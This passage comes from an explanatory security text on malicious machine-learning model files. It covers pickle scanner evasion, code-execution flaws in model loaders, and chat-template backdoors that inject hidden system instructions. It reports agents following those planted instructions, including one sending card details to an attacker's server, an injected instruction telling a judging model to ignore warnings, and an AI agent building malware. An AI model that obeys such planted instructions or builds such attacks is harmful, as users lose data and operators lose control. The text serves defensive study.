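A scanner's general weakness is that it may parse a file differently from the program that loads it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for such differences with a tool called PickleCloak. They found 22 ways five machine-learning libraries can load a pickle, often through several layers of archives and compression. The scanners they tested missed 19 of these entirely. They also found nine errors that could make a scanner stop or crash on a file that the library would load normally, and seven of these defeated every scanner. According to The Hacker News, JFrog separately found flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files pass as safe.

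Even a scanner that parses every file correctly may have an incomplete denylist of dangerous functions. Denylists include `exec`, but Python libraries also contain ordinary functions that pass their arguments to `exec` or something like it. PickleCloak searched for these automatically. It traced how each function used its arguments, then used a language model to write and test an exploit. Liu and colleagues found 133 usable functions, and 89% of them got past even the best scanner. They reported their findings to the developers concerned, who can add the functions to their denylists, but any new library version may contain others.

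An allowlist avoids this problem, since it rejects names that nobody has approved. But it assumes that an approved name still refers to the same code. Qin and colleagues showed one way to break this assumption. Their pickle alters Python's function table, as described earlier, and then refers to a function by its number in that table. ModelScan missed both of their test files. PickleScan flagged them, but only because they imported an unfamiliar module, and it didn't identify the dangerous function they would have called.

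*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) attacks the same assumption from outside the file. Its strongest variant uses a Python package that replaces a standard class with a version that can also run code. The accompanying pickle names only that class, which is on PyTorch's allowlist, so the weights-only loader accepts the name and uses the attacker's version. The loader stopped only 39 of 1,000 such models, and Pradhan and colleagues describe the attack as the first known to evade it.

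The claim holds only if the victim installs the attacker's package before loading the model, which is a major limitation. A package can run code when a program imports it, so an attacker whose package is already installed has little need for the pickle. The weights-only loader was not meant to protect a computer whose Python installation an attacker has already altered. The other two ShadowPickle variants require the victim to turn off weights-only loading, and the loader stopped all 2,000 of those models when it was on.

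The attack is more of a problem for hubs, because their scanners examine the pickle while the harmful code is in a package elsewhere. None of the scanners on Hugging Face flagged the strongest variant. Some models come with a list of extra packages to install, so users may not find a request to install one strange, but it isn't routine. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 files listing such packages in the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

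Pradhan and colleagues report a 63% evasion rate for this variant, averaged over five very different tools. PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 1,000 models, and ModelTracer detected 821. Fickling detected all 1,000, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so a user would learn very little from its warnings.

### Judging a call by its context

False alarms are a serious problem for scanners that rely on names. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, or 25.1%. The sample was unusual, because 685 of the models had no valid scan result on Hugging Face and the hub had labelled the other 21 unsafe. PickleScan flagged all 21. Pradhan and colleagues recorded no false alarms from PickleScan in 3,000 harmless models, but they had selected models that Hugging Face's scanners, including PickleScan, had already passed. The rate for ordinary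 uploads probably lies between these figures.

Many of the false alarms involve functions with both harmless and harmful uses. A YOLO model may use `getattr` to find the function that makes its predictions, while an attacker may use it to reach something dangerous. Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to tell these uses apart by examining what the file does with each function.

DITTO first lets the normal machine-learning library open the file and find the pickle, so it can't miss a pickle that the library would load. It then takes over from the pickle machine and imitates it. Routine instructions build values as usual, but when an instruction would import, call or alter something potentially dangerous, DITTO records the operation and puts a placeholder on the stack. If a later instruction uses the placeholder, DITTO records that too. It then discards the steps unconnected to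 a suspicious operation and uses a language model to assess whether the rest are consistent with loading a model. In one malicious file, this filtering reduced 258 recorded steps to two: the import of a function that executes Python text and a call to it with the attacker's text.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It detected every malicious model and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also detected every malicious model it could scan, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO took about 4.2 seconds per model, compared with about 0.2 seconds for PickleScan.

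The difference in false alarms matters because malicious models are rare. Suppose a hub receives 10,000 pickle files, of which 10 are malicious. At the rates in this test, DITTO would produce about 70 false alarms and PickleScan nearly 2,900. A small team could investigate DITTO's warnings by hand, but it would probably start to ignore warnings if it received thousands of them.

Qin and colleagues call their benchmark PickleBench. Pradhan and colleagues use the same name for a different collection, in which they inserted their own attacks into popular text-generation models, so scores on the two can't be compared. DITTO's benchmark doesn't include the ShadowPickle attacks. DITTO would probably miss the strongest variant, because it uses PyTorch's allowlist to decide which names are routine and assumes that nobody has tampered with the user's Python installation.

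DITTO's results also depend on the language model that makes the final judgement. The main test used a version of DeepSeek-V4. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms across three runs of the main test, the model's explanation described harmless behaviour but its verdict was "likely malicious".

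The recorded steps contain text from the pickle, so an attacker can also use the pickle to give the language model instructions. Qin and colleagues tested this with a file containing a malicious command and an instruction for the model to ignore any warnings. DITTO still identified the command, but they call the test preliminary and accept that more sophisticated instructions might succeed.

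## Code reached through configuration files, custom modules and computation graphs

A repository without pickle files can still run code when loaded. It may contain Python modules that define the model, or a configuration that makes the loading library import code, and some formats store the model's computation as a program. Scanners for pickle files mostly miss these routes. Siddiq and colleagues ran PickleScan, ModelScan and two other scanners on repositories with custom code, and the scanners reported nothing in the Python functions that could run during loading. The repositories may have contained no attack, but these tools mainly examine serialised files and don't analyse the rest of a repository.

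### Custom modules and `trust_remote_code`

Transformers has built-in Python classes for common architectures. For a new architecture, the developer supplies Python files, and an entry in the configuration specifies which of them Transformers should import. The code in these files runs on import, before Transformers reads any weights.

By default, Transformers refuses to import a model's custom Python modules. The user can allow it by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. This setting only records the user's consent. Transformers doesn't inspect the code or limit what it can do, whether the user has read every file or only copied the setting from the model's web page.

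Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. The share is small but includes well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, and developers created 4,898 such repositories in April 2025 alone. Reviewing the code would be a lot of work, because 67,009 Python files across five model hubs could run during loading. Automated tools help only modestly. Bandit, which searches Python code for risky patterns, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. However, 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program if a condition is false and are rarely dangerous.

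### A configuration field that loaded code

A Transformers configuration is a JSON file, which holds data but no executable code. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372, a flaw that let a single string in this file cause code to run even with `trust_remote_code` turned off.

When Transformers read the configuration file, it copied every entry onto its own configuration object, including entries with the same names as its internal settings. One of these settings, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. If the value looked like a hub repository name, in the form `owner/title`, Transformers treated the repository as a kernel, a piece of optimised code for graphics processors. It then downloaded the repository and imported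 it as a Python package. The `trust_remote_code` check covered custom model classes but not kernels, so the attacker's code ran without a warning.

The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal entry whenever it saved a configuration and replaced the public version of the setting whenever it read one, but neither step removed the internal entry from a downloaded file.

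The attack worked only on computers with an optional package called `kernels` installed. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but only about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` in the same period. Neither figure is a count of users, but the `kernels` figure is probably the better guide to how many installations were exposed. Pluto Security argues that computers with `kernels` were the most valuable targets, because servers with graphics processors tend to have the package and often hold cloud credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, whereas Pluto Security traces the flaw to a change in version 4.56.0.

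Transformers 5.3.0 ignores the dangerous configuration entry and a similar one. Pluto Security would prefer an allowlist of entries to this short denylist. The release also requires `trust_remote_code` for any kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. This requirement matters more because it applies however a kernel's name reaches the loader.

Users had little reason to update quickly, because the release notes listed the fix in one line among routine changes and the public vulnerability record did not appear until 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

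### Three flaws in Diffusers

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It assembles each model's components into a pipeline, and a repository can supply its own pipeline code. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described three flaws that let this code run without the user's consent. Zaban and Shani published it in July, about three months after Hugging Face released a fix.

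Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. The `download` function read the configuration, checked whether the user had allowed custom code, and fetched the files. The loader then read the configuration again from disk, worked out which pipeline file to use, and imported it. The check was only in `download`, so an attacker could run code by getting the loader to import a file that `download` had not detected.

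CVE-2026-44827 occurred when the user didn't specify a custom pipeline, so its name defaulted to `None`. The loader inserted `None` into a file name and looked for `None.py`, but `download` did not. Any repository containing a file with that name could therefore run code under the default settings. The file could also return a working pipeline, so the user would see no sign of a problem.

CVE-2026-45804 arose because `download` fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, each for the newest version of the repository. An attacker who controlled the repository could add custom code between the two requests. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to target a chosen victim but long enough to catch some users of a popular model. If 100,000 people a day download a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, an average of 0.35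 of them are between the two requests at any moment (100,000 × 0.3 ÷ 86,400), so an attacker who made the change three times would catch about one person. The attacker would have to undo each change quickly, because `download` would stop for anyone who arrived later. People who already had all the files in their cache were safe.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three related cases reported by the GitHub user Vancir. In one, the victim loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and `download` looked for custom code only in the model's repository. In the other two, the model was in a local folder, so Diffusers didn't call `download` and skipped the check, whether the custom code was in that folder or in a pipeline on the hub. All three require more than `None.py` does, since the victim has to choose the attacker's pipeline or already have the attacker's files.

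Zaban and Shani classify all of these as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which a program checks one thing and later uses another. Only the 0.3-second gap is a race in the strict sense. In the other cases, the check would miss the code even if the files never changed, much as the check in Transformers missed kernels. All of the flaws arose because the check and the import were in different parts of the program, so the check could be wrong about what the import would run. Diffusers 0.38.0 moved the check to the function that imports the code. The Hacker News reports that the library's maintainers advise users who can't upgrade to search local folders for unexpected Python files before loading those folders.

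Zaban and Shani found a similar gap in Transformers that affects users who have consented. In some cases, Transformers reads the configuration from one version of a repository and then fetches the Python code from a newer one. It prints a warning but runs the code anyway. A user could review a harmless file and then run a malicious replacement.

A milder flaw writes code to disk without running it. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), a notice from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, covers Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. Some repositories include a Python file with their own code for generating text. Transformers copied this file into its module cache before asking the user for permission, and left it there if the user declined. An attacker would still need a later load that trusted the cached copy, which is possible where several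 jobs share a cache. CERT/CC knew of no fix when it published the notice on 1 September 2026, and recommended checking or clearing the cache.

### Objects named in a configuration

Some libraries create objects directly from a configuration, which can make them vulnerable even without custom modules. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined three libraries that do this with Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. An entry in the configuration names a class and its arguments, and Hydra imports the class and creates the object. But Hydra also accepts the name of any function and calls it with the arguments in the file, so a model's configuration can import and call functions as the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes do in a pickle.

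The libraries were NeMo from NVIDIA, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed settings from a downloaded model to Hydra without checking them. Uni2TS and FlexTok used only safetensors for their weights. FlexTok could even read its settings from descriptive text in the safetensors header. The safetensors parser correctly treated this text as data, but FlexTok then passed it to Hydra.

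Hydra's developers responded with a denylist of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found it easy to bypass because it compares names, and the same Python function can be available under several names. NVIDIA's fix in NeMo 2.3.2 is stronger. It first checks that the name begins with an approved package, then looks up the object and checks what it is or which module it really comes from. A shell function reached through a NeMo module still belongs to an operating-system module, so NeMo rejects it.

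The developers of all three libraries fixed the flaws in 2025, and Unit 42 had found no malicious models that exploited them by December of that year. It also counted more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Many of those uses may be harmless, but a user who checks only the weight format would not notice a harmful one.

### Formats that store computation

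Some formats store a model's computation along with its weights, usually as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a multiplication, and the connections carry tensors between operations. The risk depends largely on which operations the format allows.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes most layers by name and settings, but a Lambda layer contains a Python function written by the model's developer. Keras stores the function's compiled code in the model file, so an attacker can store a harmful function there instead. Keras 3 has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks the rebuilding of these functions.

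CVE-2025-1550 allowed a Keras model file to bypass safe mode without a Lambda layer. The file's configuration could name any Python module and function on the victim's computer, along with arguments, and Keras would import and call the function during loading. This is nearly the same weakness that Unit 42 found in the libraries that use Hydra. The Keras flaw affected versions 3.0 to 3.8, and version 3.9 fixed it.

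TorchScript stores a model as a program in a restricted form of Python that includes conditions and loops. PyTorch runs this program in its own interpreter. The program can't directly import arbitrary Python functions, as a pickle can, but it can use PyTorch's built-in operators, including the two used to bypass weights-only loading.

SavedModel, a format used by Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, raises the same issue without any bug. Its graphs can include operations that read and write files, which developers may need for tasks such as loading a vocabulary. TensorFlow's security guidance describes models as programs and advises running untrusted ones in a sandbox. TensorAbuse, an attack described in a 2025 paper, combines ordinary TensorFlow operations to leak files and open a shell. Such operations can run when the model handles a request, so an attack may still occur after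 the model has loaded without incident.

ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, is more restrictive. Its standard operators are almost all mathematical, and none of them starts a process or writes a file. A model can use custom operators, but only if the user has installed a library that implements them. ONNX can keep large tensors in separate files, which the model refers to by path. Older versions of the ONNX library didn't check these paths properly, so a malicious model could make the library read files outside the model's folder. Even a purely mathematical graph can contain a backdoor, but the backdoor affects the model's output and not the host.

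### Memory errors in model parsers

Even a file that contains only numbers can create a weird machine if its parser has a memory error. The firm that runs Assistant-7B in llama.cpp avoids the Python flaws described above, but llama.cpp is written in C++, which doesn't check memory accesses automatically.

Sizes and counts in model files are a common source of parser bugs. Suppose a parser needs 16 bytes for each setting in a GGUF file and stores the total in a 64-bit number, which wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A malicious header gives the number of settings as 2⁶⁰ + 1. The correct total is 2⁶⁴ + 16 bytes, but the parser calculates 16. It reserves space for one setting, then starts writing the rest over the memory that follows. A parser can prevent this by rejecting any count that is too large for the file. In 2024, Databricks reported several memory errors in llama.cpp's GGUF parser, some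 of them caused by unchecked counts, and the project's developers fixed them.

A memory overflow is harder to exploit than a pickle. Overwriting memory at random will probably crash the program, so the attacker needs to predict what lies next to the reserved space and get past the operating system's protections. But no consent setting applies, because the parser has to read the header before it can do anything else.

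### Two campaigns on Hugging Face in 2026

An attacker may not need a flaw in a library. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The repository copied almost all of OpenAI's description but added an instruction to run one of two files, `start.bat` or `loader.py`. Victims ran the attacker's program themselves, so the attack did not involve Transformers or its consent check.

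The Python file first printed fake training results to look like a real loader. It then fetched a command from a public website for sharing text, which let the attacker change the command without touching the repository. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, it failed silently.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Pluto Security cites this number as evidence that even a crude attack can spread widely. HiddenLayer, which discovered the repository, says it is almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names matching one of two auto-generated patterns. The true number of victims is unknown.

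In November, the security company JFrog found a campaign that used custom modules. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. A new account had published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, with a configuration that directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, these files collected passwords and access keys from the server's settings. The repository also contained two pickles with the same code and a chat template that tried to run commands.

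The code sent stolen data to another Hugging Face repository, using an access key the attacker had put in the files, so limiting a company's servers to contacting only Hugging Face would not have stopped the theft. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the computer that had created it and published that computer's secrets. From these secrets, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, had built and tested the attack. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

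Five hours later, the same account published another model with no weights or pickle files, and Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else's data had been stolen.

### Isolating the loading process

Pluto Security recommends treating every model load as if it could run code, whatever the safety settings. In practice, one process downloads the files without interpreting them, using a pinned revision (an exact version of the repository that the user has chosen). A separate worker, such as a container or a virtual machine, then loads the model with no stored credentials, no outbound network connection and access to very few files.

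These measures stop some attacks completely. An attack exploiting CVE-2026-4372 would have failed without a network connection, because the configuration contained only the name of the attacker's repository and Transformers had to fetch the code during loading. Pinning a revision prevents attackers from exploiting the 0.3-second gap between requests in Diffusers, because both requests then return the same version. It also prevents Transformers from fetching code newer than the version the user reviewed, although code in a second repository needs its own pin.

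Other attacks would still run, but the attacker would gain less from them. A malicious `None.py` would be part of the pinned revision and would execute in the worker, but it would have no credentials to steal and no way to send data out. An exploit for a parser bug would be limited in the same way unless the attacker could also escape from the worker. Escaping is easier from a container than from a virtual machine because a container shares the host's operating system. If a worker must have network access to download models, ThreatRoundup advises blocking uploads to Hugging Face, which would have stopped the data theft in JFrog's case.

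Attackers often use credentials to turn one compromised worker into a larger breach. In July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a Hugging Face dataset-processing worker, and the attacker then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters.

Isolation is harder to maintain once the model is in use. A worker can load Assistant-7B without any customer data, but the assistant must read e-mails to answer them, and any custom module it needs to run can read them too. The firm could have the isolated worker save only the tensors, in safetensors format, and then run the model from them in a trusted program. This keeps the attacker's code out of that program, but works only if the program supports the model's architecture. If the code altered the weights during loading, as Sleepy Pickle does, the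 saved tensors would still contain the changes.

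## Chat templates that run on every request

Isolating the loading process gives little protection against a malicious chat template, because the inference engine runs the template later, each time a user sends a message. It often does so in the same process that handles the user's data. If the engine lets templates reach too much of Python, an attacker can use one to run commands on the host. Even if the engine prevents this, the template still writes the model's prompt, so an attacker can use it to add instructions that the user never sees.

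### What a template does

A language model has no built-in way to tell who wrote which part of its input. During training it learns that certain markers separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and its own replies. The template has to reproduce those markers. Here is a short one for an invented set of markers:

`{% for m in messages %}({{ m.role }}) {{ m.content }} (end) {% endfor %}(assistant)`

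Jinja runs the commands between the percent signs, which here form a loop over the messages. It replaces each expression in double braces with its value and copies the remaining text unchanged. Suppose a conversation consists of a system message from the operator, "Answer briefly.", and a user message, "What is a tensor?". The template produces this text:

`(system) Answer briefly. (end) (user) What is a tensor? (end) (assistant)`

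The final marker shows where the model's reply should begin. Real templates also handle tool calls, images and optional reasoning, so they are longer and need a language with loops and conditions.

A GGUF file stores the chat template among the settings near its start, as `tokenizer.chat_template`, so anyone can replace it without changing the weights that follow. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that model developers usually publish full-precision weights and leave the GGUF versions to volunteers. Most users of these files therefore run a template that a stranger could have changed.

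### Templates that run commands on the host

A template can read an object's attributes, as the example does with `m.role`. Python objects also have internal attributes that lead to other objects, and a chain of these can reach functions that start programs. Jinja has a sandboxed environment that blocks access to such attributes, but a developer has to choose it.

The llama-cpp-python package, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, took the chat template from the GGUF file and ran it in the ordinary, unsandboxed environment whenever it built a prompt. A malicious file could therefore run any command on the host. OSV (2024) lists the flaw as CVE-2024-34359, and the matching GitHub advisory, OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024), rates it 9.6 out of 10. Version 0.2.72 of the package fixed it.

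Two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, a program for serving models to many users. CERT/CC published an advisory on the flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in April 2026. The part of SGLang that ranks documents by their relevance to a query rendered templates without a sandbox. Because the attacker's code was in the model file, a request from one of the victim's own employees could trigger it. CERT/CC recommended Jinja's sandboxed environment and had received no reply from the maintainers at the time. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, SGLang adopted the sandbox nine days after the advisory and released the change in version 0.5.11. The Hacker News (2026) adds that vLLM, another popular serving program, had blocked the same attack in late 2025.

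### Templates that add hidden instructions

Fogel and colleagues studied a template that never leaves the sandbox. The attacker chooses a trigger, which is a phrase that users are likely to write, and a payload, which is an instruction for the model. If T is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template T′ works as follows:

T′(m) = payload + T(m), if the latest user message in m contains the trigger

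T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The payload goes at the start of the prompt, formatted as a system message. In the tensor example, it would come before the operator's instruction, "Answer briefly." Models learn to give system messages more authority than user messages, and the model can't distinguish this one from a message the operator wrote. Without the trigger, the two templates produce identical text, so ordinary testing won't reveal the difference.

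A sandbox doesn't stop this attack because the template only reads the messages, checks a condition and writes text, which every template must be able to do. A sandbox can block the function that starts a program, but it can't detect whether a sentence in the prompt serves the user or the attacker. Software with the fix for CVE-2024-34359 therefore remains exposed.

Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and 500 with the altered one, then repeated both runs with the trigger added to every question. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the payload was an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers.

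When the trigger was present, the altered template cut average accuracy from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and confident. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia. In the other conditions, each model's largest change in accuracy averaged 1.7 percentage points across models. GPT-OSS-20B had the biggest change, at 6 points, but the altered template can't have caused it, because in those conditions the model received the same text as it would have from the original template.

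Larger models were often easier to attack. Among the Llama models, accuracy under attack fell from 19.2% for the smallest (1 billion parameters) to 0.2% for the largest (70 billion). Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also follow the attacker's instructions more faithfully, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly.

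Another payload contained an instruction for the models to include a web address chosen by the attacker. On average, they included it in about 90% of triggered replies when the instruction called for a visible address, 81% for one hidden in a web-page comment, and 67% for an encoded one. They never included it without both the altered template and the trigger.

The choice of inference engine made little difference. For three of the models, success rates in Ollama, vLLM and SGLang differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. This is expected, since each engine runs the template before the model processes anything.

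### Effects on agents

A model that acts through tools can do more damage than one that only answers questions. Fogel and colleagues ran three models on two agent benchmarks, for a total of 3,868 episodes by their count. In AgentDojo, the agent works on a user's task, such as managing a bank account, while the attacker tries to make it do something else. In Agent Security Bench, the attacker tries to make the agent use a malicious tool.

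| Model | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: user's task completed (original template → attack) | Agent Security Bench: malicious tool used (altered template, no trigger → trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | 60.9% | 35.0% → 15.7% | 3.5% → 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 54.4% → 34.0% | 15.0% → 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 58.2% → 42.7% | 7.0% → 15.8% |

In AgentDojo, agents almost never pursued the attacker's goal without the trigger. But once the attack started, they completed fewer of their users' tasks, so some victims would probably notice that something had gone wrong.

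Qwen3-8B was the hardest to hijack. It writes out its reasoning before acting, and in about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks it reasoned only about the user's task. In another 28% it ran out of tokens before it could act. Fogel and colleagues regard this resistance as a side effect of how the model works and expect a more explicit payload to succeed more often.

Both benchmarks come with defences against prompt injection, most of which mark or separate text from untrusted sources. These barely protected Mistral-8B, because the payload arrives as a system message rather than through a tool or document. A stricter defence lowered the attack's success rate on Agent Security Bench from 83.0% to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its harmless tasks.

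Fogel and colleagues also tried the attack on browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. They gave it an altered copy of Qwen3-14B and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. The trigger was wording found on payment forms, so the user didn't have to type it. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in the other three trials. Seven trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a user could lose card details without seeing any sign of it.

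### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* observes that most practitioners have little visibility into what their models are told at runtime. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them, and the site's scanners raised no warnings. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an application for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

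Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports the largest published search, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Counting each download as a victim, as the title does, probably overstates the harm.

Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k. Each file contained an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The program was a remote access trojan that could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and capture images from the webcam, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report. Inference engines use the list of tensors to find the data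 they need, so they never read anything after the last tensor. The models worked normally, and the trojan stayed inactive.

The attacker needed somebody to extract the trojan and start it. On 26 November, Mir2k changed both templates so that the model would begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. Running the command would unpack the trojan from the model file and launch it. Chatting with the model was harmless unless the user ran the command.

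The attacker added the command after the models were online. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the trojan but not the altered template. A scanner that examined only the templates would have passed these early copies, so a hub has to scan a model again whenever it changes.

The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and were aimed at agents. When a phrase as common as "What is" appeared, their templates added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with command-line access might follow it without asking anyone. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

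Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, matched the malicious original's.

*Canary*, an undated audit by an unnamed author, claims to have found 24 malicious templates in about 185,000 GGUF models, with no false positives. That is roughly one in 7,700 models, compared with about one in 45,000 in Düzgün's scan, which found five in 226,310 GGUF repositories. *Canary* also looks for templates that suppress content or respond differently to certain words, so its definition may be broader. Malicious templates seem rare by either count, although both searches could have missed well-disguised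 ones.

### Comparing, reviewing and replacing templates

Users can check a template against the original much more easily than they can check quantised weights, because quantisation gives the volunteer no reason to change the template. The firm that downloaded Assistant-7B can extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool that compares the templates in two GGUF files and lists every added or removed line.

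The firm has to extract the template from the file it downloaded. Pillar Security (2025), the company where Fogel works, warned that a hub's web page can display a clean template while the file contains a malicious one. A difference from the original doesn't prove an attack, because many organisations add their own system prompts or safety rules, so somebody has to read the changes. If the original developer is the attacker, the comparison won't reveal the attack.

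Reading a template as code can reveal an attack even when there is no trusted original to compare it with. Fogel and colleagues recommend looking for a loop over the messages, a condition that checks the user's text for a particular phrase, and a system message that depends on that condition. Each has legitimate uses, but together they are suspicious, especially if the added text contains web addresses or tells the model to keep something secret. The altered templates in the study contained fewer than ten extra lines, which a reader could easily overlook among several hundred.

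An attacker can also disguise the trigger or scatter the logic across the template to defeat an automated scanner. Human reviewers have an advantage because they can reject a template that is hard to understand without working out what it does. Manual review may be manageable for a hub, since Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues. A hub could review each distinct template once and treat any new one as unreviewed code.

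Replacing the template at deployment is probably the best option for the firm that runs Assistant-7B. The firm can review the developer's template, store it with its own application, and configure the engine to use that copy instead of the template in the model file. The engine then never runs the volunteer's template, so the firm doesn't have to decide whether it is malicious. The replacement must use the markers the model was trained on. The firm should also test every engine function it uses, because a setting that works for chat may not apply elsewhere. SGLang's document-ranking code, for example, set up its own template environment.

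A replacement template can also help against hostile users. Fogel and colleagues wrote one that removes role markers from users' messages and labels the messages as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised the average refusal rate for malicious requests by about 12 percentage points across seven models. These measures don't protect against a malicious template, which could leave them out.

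Replacing the template would have removed Mir2k's PowerShell command but left the trojan in the file. Extra data is easy to find in a GGUF file because the list of tensors shows where the data should end. Suppose the last tensor in Assistant-7B begins at byte 3,950,000,000 and takes up 50,000,000 bytes. The file should be about 4,000,000,000 bytes long, plus a little padding. If it is 11 million bytes longer, somebody has added something that the model doesn't need. Düzgün's free scanner, GGUF Radar, checks for both extra data and suspicious templates, and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. A signature on the whole file would also reveal any template or trailing data added after signing.

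## Hidden behaviour and hidden data in the weights

Suppose the firm that runs Assistant-7B loads it with a parser that has no known bugs, uses a template it has reviewed, and has checked that nothing follows the last tensor in the file. Then an attacker who altered the file could have changed only the numbers in the tensors. Those numbers largely determine what the assistant writes and can also store data unrelated to language, but they can't start a process on the firm's server.

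### Programs compiled into weights

Developers usually obtain weights by training, but a compiler can also calculate them from a program. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short, readable programs into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wanted to give researchers networks with known workings for testing tools that interpret trained networks.

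A transformer alternates between two types of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text by giving each position a weighted average of values from other positions. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately. Tracr translates each step of a program into one of these two types of layer.

One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x with 1 and every other token with 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. For the input x, a, c, x, the compiled model works as follows:

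| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark, from a feed-forward layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marks that the attention layer averages | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The feed-forward weights act as a lookup table that returns 1 for x. In the attention layer, Tracr multiplies the scores by a large factor (100 by default), so the positions the program selects share almost all the attention weight equally.

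Lindner and colleagues don't expect anyone to compile a full language model this way, and Tracr leaves out normalisation, a step in which real models rescale their internal numbers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) describes a compiler that handles normalisation and adds exact arithmetic to existing language models without training. The rescaling factor can vary more than 250-fold between tokens, so the compiled circuit carries a reference value alongside each number and works with their ratio, which rescaling doesn't change. On six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication, the altered IBM model scored 99.17% and the altered Alibaba model scored 100%. The number of non-zero weights in the compiled part was less than 0.06% of the model's parameter count.

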